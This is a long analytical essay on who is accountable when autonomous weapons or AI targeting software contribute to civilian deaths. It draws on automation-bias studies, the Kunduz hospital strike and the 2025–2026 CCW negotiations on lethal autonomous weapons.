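Being at fault for a launch is also different from being guilty of the deaths that follow. Courts can convict the sleepy driver because legislatures created offences for dangerous driving that causes death, but war crimes law has few equivalents. Other areas of law do not require personal control. *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* gives the example of companies and managers, who can be liable for accidents in their workplaces. The second premise is therefore roughly right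 about serious crimes but too strict about accountability in general.

### Decisions divided among many people

The third premise seems to assume that one person must have made the whole decision. But if three people push a car off a cliff, each is responsible even though none could have moved it alone. In the radar strike, the headquarters officer could be held accountable for setting a limit that ignored military value, the reviewer for failing to test how the munition applied that limit, and the engineer for leaving military value out of the software. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* (2024), a policy brief, similarly treats each person, decision and technology that leads to the use of force as a point where accountability can apply or fail.

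Shared responsibility makes moral sense, but in practice, when many people share the blame, often none of them is held accountable. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) describes how this happens in ordinary air strikes. The person who estimates the casualties may feel the commander pushed for an unrealistically low number. The commander may believe the strike was within the limit and the intelligence was good. Both can blame the intelligence staff for missing a store of explosives. An AI system adds engineers, testers and the workers who labelled its training data, all of whom can make similar excuses.

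Bo argues that responsibility is hard to assign both because many people are involved and because people and software influence each other's mistakes. She cites Jonathan Kwik's idea of a "forced error", a human mistake that something earlier in the system made inevitable. For example, an officer makes a forced error when he approves a strike because every screen in front of him shows the same wrong label.

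Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Bo cites research on aviation accidents, which found that people continued to hold the pilot responsible as automated systems took over more of the flying. She sees a similar tendency in some cases involving self-driving cars. An army could likewise appear to close the gap by punishing whichever officer gave the final approval. That might make officers more careful, but it would give the people who set the thresholds no reason to change them.

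Champagne and Tonkens's *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* proposes "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees in advance to take the blame for whatever autonomous weapons do. A general who had to accept responsibility for every death caused by the radar munition would probably ask many more questions about it before the war.

Such a promise could justify dismissing the general or forcing her to resign, but not convicting her of a war crime, because volunteering for punishment does not make someone guilty. The families might also suspect that the army had paid her to take the blame. The idea would work better if she also had the power to change the settings or withdraw the weapon, since she would then be answering for decisions she could have made differently.

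### Whether the human approver really judges the strike

The third premise may be false for decision-support software. An officer who sees both the target and the casualty forecast before approving a strike can make the judgment and know the circumstances. Sparrow thought requiring human approval would avoid the problem in the short to medium term. But he noticed that a version of it returns when the human relies on information from an AI, as a fighter pilot does if a computer marks each aircraft on the screen as friend or foe.

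Whether the officer really judges the strike depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its reliability warrants. In 2003, two accidents involving the American Patriot air-defence missile killed three people. Errors in the missile's automated tracking and identification system contributed to the accidents, as did the crews' established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

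*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites those accidents as background to an experiment with roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had either ten or seven seconds to identify a partly or entirely obscured aircraft.

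After most of these answers, participants received advice and could change their minds. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its answer was correct.

Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. This figure understates how readily they gave way, because someone who already agrees with an adviser has nothing to change. If correct and incorrect advice were equally common, as the design implies, the adviser would have disagreed with the participant about half the time. If people switched only when it disagreed, the share of disagreements in which they gave way was

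$$\frac{0.23}{0.5} = 0.46$$

So participants may have given way in nearly half of all disagreements, to advice that was no more accurate than a coin toss.

When the advice came from an algorithm, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 percent chance of switching, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. A little training could therefore make an approver more deferential. Describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points on average.

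People also deferred to human advisers, and the extensively trained human analyst changed their minds most often. An officer who accepts a colleague's target without checking it may be judging no more independently than one who accepts a program's.

The participants were members of the public answering a survey, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Horowitz and Kahn argue that we have no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently. That is doubtful, because soldiers train on their equipment and may know its record. Training could make them more sceptical of the system, while months of seeing it get targets right could make them less so.

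In a more recent experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) studied people who checked facts online with the help of AI predictions. Participants gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgment, but they also made less effort when the AI's confidence was high. The researchers calculated that the best policy was to automate those cases and leave the uncertain ones to people. A similar policy in targeting might reduce errors, but it would also remove the human approver from the strikes for which the software's confidence was highest. If one of those strikes killed civilians, the third premise would be true again.

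Neither experiment tested officers approving real strikes. An army could test its own officers by secretly adding targets it knows are wrong to a training exercise and counting how many they reject. If they rejected nearly all of them, an officer's approval would be good evidence that he had judged the strike. If they rejected only half, a government could hardly claim that requiring an officer's approval ensures that someone has judged each strike.

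### Machines as defendants

The fourth premise is the least controversial. Human Rights Watch points out that a machine lacks the intent a crime requires, and that international courts generally try only "natural persons". Sparrow argues that restricting a machine's movements or destroying it would count as punishment only if the machine could suffer in a way that might move people to sympathy. Such a machine would have moral claims of its own, so sending it to war in place of soldiers would still put someone at risk.

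Philosophers have attacked this premise from opposite directions. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* looks for reasons to punish the machine itself. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow's idea of a machine that makes genuine decisions without being responsible for them is incoherent. On this view, if the machine isn't responsible, the real decisions belong to the people behind it. That is clearly right about a preset ceiling. The munition only compared four with five, much as a thermostat compares a room's temperature with its setting, and somebody had chosen what it would compare.

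Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, want judges to recognise "digital subordinates" and "digital co-perpetrators". They would adapt the rules on commanders and accomplices so that judges can hold people, rather than the software, liable for what systems such as Lavender contribute to a crime. But Lavender's targets went to human officers, who are already subordinates capable of committing crimes. The harder problem in that case is proving what the officers knew, and relabelling the software would not solve it.

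### Strikes that people decide

Heller objects that even if all four premises were true, software would be a new problem only if it led to more deaths for which no one is accountable than occur when states use only human soldiers. In ordinary warfare, a soldier who attacks a vehicle in the honest belief that it is an enemy tank commits no war crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions.

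The 2015 gunship attack on the Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz shows how large the existing accountability gap can be. The crew was looking for an insurgent-controlled building about 400 metres away, and the hospital matched the target's general description.

U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* reports that Doctors Without Borders (MSF) had given American officials the hospital's correct coordinates. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list, but the aircrew did not have ready access to it during the attack. They opened fire at about 2:08 a.m., and MSF began alerting American officials at about 2:19. The warning passed through several levels of command before the ground commander realised what was happening and stopped the attack at about 2:38. The military's investigation found that at least 30 people had died.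 MSF later put the number at 42, including 14 of its staff.

People, not software, chose the hospital as a target. Those who fired on it did not know it was a hospital, though others did, so human organisations can also separate a decision from the facts it depends on.

The military assigned three generals from outside Afghanistan and more than a dozen specialists to investigate the attack. They interviewed over 65 witnesses and collected more than 3,000 pages of documents. CENTCOM (2016) declined to call the attack a war crime, a label it said is "typically reserved for intentional acts".

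The military suspended one officer from command, reprimanded seven people in writing, sent six to counselling and ordered two to retrain, but prosecuted none of the 16 people it blamed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon disciplines 16 for deadly attack on Doctors Without Borders hospital* (2016). CENTCOM also made condolence payments to more than 170 individuals and families.

The US military rarely disciplines anyone for strikes that kill civilians. The Pentagon held nobody accountable for the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul. Human Rights Watch (2021) objected that the information the Pentagon released did not justify clearing everyone of criminal recklessness or negligence. The New York Times obtained the military's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in the air war in the Middle East since 2014. None of the records it received contained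 a finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action.

Heller is therefore right that removing the software would not restore an earlier period of accountability. Bo accepts that a gap already exists but denies that it is inevitable. She attributes it to laws aimed mainly at intended harm, a lack of political will, and a belief that some mistakes are bound to happen. Hathaway and Khan similarly find significant evidence that some "mistakes" in war are criminally culpable.

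Software could still widen the existing gap by speeding up attacks. In the Kunduz investigation, three generals took about seven weeks and produced 3,000 pages to establish why one building was hit. An army that attacks a thousand targets in a day cannot investigate every doubtful strike that thoroughly. Unless it keeps detailed records automatically, it may never learn which strikes were mistakes or who made them.

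Crootof argues that the main problem is IHL itself, which "has a built-in accountability gap" because it makes nobody liable for lawful but unintended harm. The radar strike may be such a case. If so, the families have no claim even if all the facts come out, just as they would have had no claim against a pilot who bombed the same radar on the same information.

### Three kinds of gap

People who argue about "the" accountability gap often mean different problems, which need different remedies.

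| Gap | What is missing | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the rules | No rule punishes the conduct or gives the victims a claim | An official approves a munition after barely reading the test results | A new offence, or compensation for lawful harm |
| In the mental element | A crime exists, but nobody had the knowledge or intent it requires | The commander launches at the radar without knowing that the missile launcher is gone | Better information for whoever launches, or a crime that covers recklessness |
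| In enforcement | Someone may be guilty, but investigators lack evidence or the authorities do not prosecute | A military keeps the findings of its inquiry secret | Independent investigators with access to the records |

Sparrow and Human Rights Watch focus mostly on the mental element, while Crootof focuses on the rules. The New York Times records suggest a problem with enforcement, although they cannot show how many of the strikes were crimes.

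According to CENTCOM, nobody involved in the Kunduz attack knew that the building was a hospital, which suggests that the mental element of a war crime was missing. But the ICTY also convicted people for recklessness, and no court has examined whether it was reckless to fire for half an hour at a building identified partly by its general description. If it was reckless, the problem was a failure to enforce the law. The people who decided not to bring charges belonged to the same armed forces as the people who carried out the attack.

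Embedded tradeoffs mainly widen the gap in the mental element, because one person sets the limit and another learns the facts. A rule that a human must approve each strike would help if the approver had enough time and information to disagree with the software. The rule would not help the families in the radar strike if the approver had the same outdated intelligence as the commander.

The same software could narrow the gap in enforcement, because its logs would be much better evidence than an officer's memory. The logs would lead to prosecutions only if someone outside the chain of command could read them and bring charges. A ban on autonomous weapons would not create such a prosecutor, and armies would still have decision-support software and piloted aircraft like the one that attacked the hospital in Kunduz.

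## What states have agreed and disputed under the CCW

Many people who see an accountability gap want a treaty to close it. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the CCW, a 1980 convention that mostly provides a framework for later agreements. Its five protocols contain the rules on particular weapons, including landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A sixth protocol could cover autonomous weapons.

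### The consensus rule

The convention's 128 parties take decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. The United States, Russia, China, Israel and Türkiye all belong to the CCW, and they are more willing to join talks that cannot impose anything on them. But the consensus rule also means that states rarely agree on anything new. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the CCW has passed no new laws regulating weapons in the past 30 years. States last tightened the protocol on mines in 1996, and their only later protocol, from 2003, covers clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

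Consensus also affects the wording. When delegations cannot settle a dispute, they look for a phrase that each side can accept by reading it in its own way. Several of the accountability clauses contain such phrases.

### What the accountability clauses require

In 2019 the parties adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles. Under one, humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another calls for accountability for developing, deploying and using new weapons, including through a responsible chain of human command and control.

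The GGE, the CCW's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), then spent years turning such principles into possible rules. Its December 2025 draft widened the earlier sentence about machines, so that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for "their decisions with regard to LAWS", not only for decisions on use. An official who sets a casualty ceiling for a munition has made a decision of this wider kind, even if nobody launches the munition for a year.

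Under the draft, states must ensure "individual accountability" for means or methods of warfare "involving the use of LAWS". This wording is stronger than that of the 2019 principles because it calls for accountable individuals, but it is also narrower because it no longer mentions developing weapons.

Governments conceded little by agreeing that responsibility cannot pass to a machine, since hardly anyone had proposed holding software legally responsible. Responsibility could still fall on the engineer, the reviewer, the headquarters officer or the commander, and the principle does not help to choose among them. The other clauses might help, but how much depends partly on whether they use "must" or "should".

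| Subject | Word used in December 2025 | What states would do |
|---|---|---|
| Individual accountability | Must | Ensure it, including through a responsible chain of human command and control |
| Incidents | Must | Have effective internal mechanisms to investigate, report and act on possible violations |
| Human legal assessment | Should | Have a human assess legal obligations, especially the effects of how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets |
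| Limits on operation | Should | Restrict the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements |
| Legal reviews | Should, "in addition to their legal obligations" | Review new weapons, and modifications with a significant impact on targeting or effects |
| Testing and training | Should | Make sure that people understand what the weapon can and cannot do |

The draft is firmest about what happens after a strike and weaker about the earlier work of setting tradeoffs. A partial exception is a clause under which people "must" consider the draft's rules when designing and developing these weapons, as well as when using them. This seems to cover the engineer's work, but the clause does not specify whether the duty belongs to the engineer, the company or the ministry that wrote the contract.

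The clause on legal assessment is similarly vague about who must make the assessment and when. In 2021 the group considered asking for judgment by "a human operator or commander", according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*. By 2025 the wording was "a human". The broader term could include a headquarters lawyer, which is useful if a headquarters sets the ceiling. The clause also sets no time for the assessment, so a state could argue that an official met the requirement by approving a ceiling years before the strike.

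An army could satisfy the investigation clause without telling the public anything, because the clause requires only internal mechanisms. Outsiders may learn little from an internal inquiry. The Pentagon, for example, has not released the findings of the American inquiry into the Minab strike.

The clause on modifications is more useful because it covers changes to a weapon's "anticipated effects" as well as to its targeting functions. Raising a ceiling on deaths from five to twenty changes the anticipated effects, even if the code stays the same. The coalition Stop Killer Robots wanted to delete the word "significant" because it thought the word would allow loose interpretations. A state could call a change in the confidence threshold from 0.9 to 0.85 insignificant. But without any qualifier, a government would have to review every minor correction, and overworked reviewers might miss the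 changes that matter.

### What changed before the final report

The last session of the GGE's mandate ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch had by then chaired 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The group adopted its final report by consensus on the last day, but several clauses had changed since December.

At least one of them, on legal reviews, became stronger. A few hours before the adoption, Türkiye included the paragraph on legal reviews in a list of those that used "must", according to a United Nations transcript. But Türkiye also stated for the record that "must" reflects only obligations that each state already has. It has not joined Additional Protocol I, and it denied that accepting the text meant accepting these rules as settled customary law. On that reading, the stronger word adds no obligation for states that do not already have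 one, which are the states that most need it.

Another change replaced the requirement for "human judgement and control" with one for "control and human judgement". According to a separate United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original but accepted the new version because it thought the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked the group to attach the word "human" to both nouns. The new wording matters for embedded tradeoffs because a government could argue that a ceiling enforced by software is itself a form of control, and that the person who set the ceiling supplied the human judgment.

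Human Rights Watch also wanted to keep an assurance that only a human can change a weapon's target and mission parameters. This would stop a munition from raising its own ceiling on civilian harm, but a headquarters could still raise it, and the reported Israeli increase after 7 October was a human decision. Türkiye added an understanding that a weapon may still act autonomously within parameters that a human authorised earlier.

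The December draft would have restricted the weapons to "military objects", but this limit disappeared before the last session. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) on the July draft, the ICRC objected to the removal of a restriction to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. It cited the December draft as a version that contained this restriction, although the wording there was looser. The words "by nature" matter because a bus carrying soldiers is a military objective only through its use and may no longer be one by the time a weapon detects it, while a tank's status seldom changes.

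The July draft also required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. An investigator who can trace a strike to a particular software version and setting is much closer to finding out who chose them. Mexico welcomed predictability, explainability and traceability as foundations for human control and accountability, according to the United Nations record of the debate.

The United States and Russia then pushed through large cuts on the last day, The Washington Post reported. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) reports that the changes came in the final 15 hours and removed the phrase "predictable and reliable". IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) also reports the deletion of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. A summary by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭,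 2026), also lists ethical considerations among the deletions, but not traceability or explainability. It describes a closed meeting with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers gone. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits.

Austria's account supports the Post's. At a preparatory meeting the following week, its delegate complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In den Bosch told the same meeting that the result was "monumental" and that each delegation had made difficult concessions. Both descriptions are fair, since it was hard to get 128 states to accept any common text on these weapons, and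 doing so meant removing some of the most specific language.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Before the adoption, in den Bosch also explained that the group understood its working description of these weapons to depend on "what a system is capable of doing", not on the purpose or main function it was designed for. Under the American directive, by contrast, the same weapon can count as semi-autonomous if its operator chooses the targets.

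The chair distinguished between a particular formation that personnel have identified and a class of targets within which the weapon chooses. A munition that searches an area for radars chooses within a class, so the hypothetical radar munition would fit the description. Delegations had disagreed about the description's scope for years. SIPRI reports in its 2026 yearbook that China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in it.

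Software that recommends targets to a person does not fit the description, because it does not engage them itself. Even if governments agreed on every disputed paragraph, the GGE's clauses would therefore not cover Lavender, the system behind the best-documented casualty ceilings, as it was used in Gaza. On the public evidence, they would also not cover Maven's part in the Minab strike, the worst known targeting error of the Iran war.

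### The radar strike under the text

In the invented radar strike, the responsibility clause applies to the headquarters officer who set the ceiling of five deaths, because setting it was a decision about the weapon. But he is responsible only "in accordance with applicable international law", and that law gives no court a clear basis for convicting him, because its rules on criminal liability and command responsibility do not fit what he did.

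The chain of command is not much more help. It includes the battalion commander and the headquarters officer but not the engineer, and it includes a civilian reviewer only if the state puts him there. A state could comply by making the battalion commander, the easiest person in the chain to identify, answer for every launch, even though he had no part in choosing the number.

The limits on operation could have prevented the strike if the commander had set a short enough search time. A cap on engagements would also limit the total harm. If the weapon may attack only when it forecasts at most five deaths, a cap of ten engagements keeps the forecast total to at most fifty. Without the cap, the total has no limit. But these measures restrict only where, when and how often a weapon attacks, and none requires anyone to ask what a target is worth.

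Restricting the munition to targets that are military objectives by nature would have made no difference, because a military radar qualifies even when it has no missiles to guide. The ICRC's other proposal in August, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, would not have applied either. The ICRC's broader position would have prevented the strike by allowing autonomous weapons only where no civilians are present, but this limit was not one of the two additions it requested.

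The deleted requirement for human review might have helped the most. A reviewer would have seen the radar, the forecast of four deaths and the limit of five before the attack, and could have asked whether the launcher still worked. He would still have needed the other unit's report. But even if he had approved the strike without looking for it, at least one person would have seen both numbers and made the decision.

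The investigation clause might not have applied after the strike, because it covers incidents that may involve a violation and the munition's log would contain no sign of one.

The December draft does not name the person accountable for the ceiling or require states to name one. A short clause could require each state to designate an official to approve the preset limits of an autonomous weapon and to record the reasons. It would not create a new crime or prohibit any weapon, so even governments that oppose new restrictions could accept it. They might still refuse, because the records would be awkward evidence in an inquiry.

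### Whether existing law is enough

Russia argues that international law already applies fully to weapons that use AI. Its delegate told the September meeting that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions or bans. He also said that such weapons could reduce harm and that states should choose their own methods of human control. The United States also opposes a binding treaty because it considers existing law sufficient. Türkiye does not want the GGE's work to become the basis for a binding treaty, and it objects to any reading that requires constant human control over a weapon.

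The Minab strike is the best evidence for this view. The attackers already had a duty to verify the target, and a new treaty repeating that duty would not have put the analyst's note about the school into the right database. Governments that break clear rules might also break more detailed ones.

States disagree about what the existing rules require when a machine chooses the target. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* argues that the duty to verify concerns the specific person or object attacked, and cites the Danish, Norwegian and American military manuals. A person who selects the target can complete this verification before deploying the weapon, but nobody can complete it when switching on a weapon that will select the target itself. On that argument, existing law may already forbid some of what Russia thinks it permits. A government can hardly rely on existing law as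 sufficient while leaving each state to decide what that law requires.

Türkiye's statement has the same weakness. It treats legal reviews as an obligation only for states that have accepted one. Existing law may therefore be enough for parties to Additional Protocol I but leave a gap for Türkiye, the United States and Israel, which are not parties. Austria warned in September that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law.

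The ICRC thinks existing law needs both clarification and additions. It struggles to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of violations, partly because the weapons would have to recognise soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It still considered the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty in 2027. Stop Killer Robots argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that responsibility is meaningful only if people have meaningful control over the weapon.

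Each side has a point about a different problem. Existing law makes many bad strikes unlawful, but neither it nor the texts that treaty supporters have defended identify who is accountable for a limit that someone else set in advance.

### Where governments stand

Support for negotiations has grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states announced that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft (Reaching Critical Will, 2025). By August 2026 the number was over 70, including 66 parties to the CCW, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). In November, the campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a higher figure, but it counts support for a binding instrument in general, which is easier to give than a commitment to a particular text.

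European governments differ over how fast to move. Austria, Belgium and Ireland joined Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in leading a push to negotiate a treaty within one year. In its statement, Britain welcomed the September report and asked for a new mandate with broad support, but did not call for a treaty.

China's position is harder to classify. In September its delegate supported developing rules within the CCW and a mandate that all could accept. In a 2022 working paper, China proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, one feature of which is that nobody can stop them once they start. Such a narrow ban would probably not cover the radar munition as long as its commander could recall it.

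No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, and few have voted against its resolutions on autonomous weapons. The Assembly adopted the first in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. A second passed a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, and led to consultations in New York. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a third by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States voted for the first two and against the third. The resolutions are not binding, so a government can support one more easily than a treaty its own army would have to follow.

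The American position also conflicts with the Pentagon's own rules. According to Xinhua's summary, parts of the 2023 directive resemble text that American diplomats helped delete in Geneva. The United States may object more to international obligations than to the safeguards, since a defence secretary can rewrite a directive but not a treaty. The diplomats may also have wanted to avoid commitments that the overdue revision of the directive would contradict.

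### The November conference

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 for a review conference, which they hold about every five years. They had to decide what to do with the GGE's report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) had called the report an incomplete record of the group's progress but a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

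Løvold (2026) describes the week's drafting in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday, but a clear majority still backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegations had put all the proposal's operative parts in square brackets, which mark text still in dispute. Some wanted to "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate", and others wanted the new agreement mainly to clarify existing law.

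On Friday and through the night, the majority gave up one demand after another. The proposed protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At around 2 a.m. the proposal was to negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions, leaving its legal force undecided. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 the text contained neither. The head of its delegation was said to have no instructions to agree to any negotiations. The conference finished shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday.

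The parties agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The work will continue until 2028, and the expert group will recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Any party can still block that step. Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they wanted, although in his account of the last night, Russia made most of the final objections.

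Whether the instrument is binding matters less for the headquarters officer than for his government. A state that ignored a binding protocol's clauses on reviews or investigations would breach international law, but the protocol would not make the officer criminally liable unless national legislators created a matching offence. A non-binding text could still be useful if armies copied it into their orders, because commanders can punish subordinates for disobeying those orders.

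Løvold argues that governments serious about new rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Groups of states have done this before, negotiating separate treaties that banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 after disappointing results in the CCW. The United States, Russia, China and Israel have joined neither treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those four could require a named official to approve every casualty ceiling, but only in the armed forces of the states that joined it.
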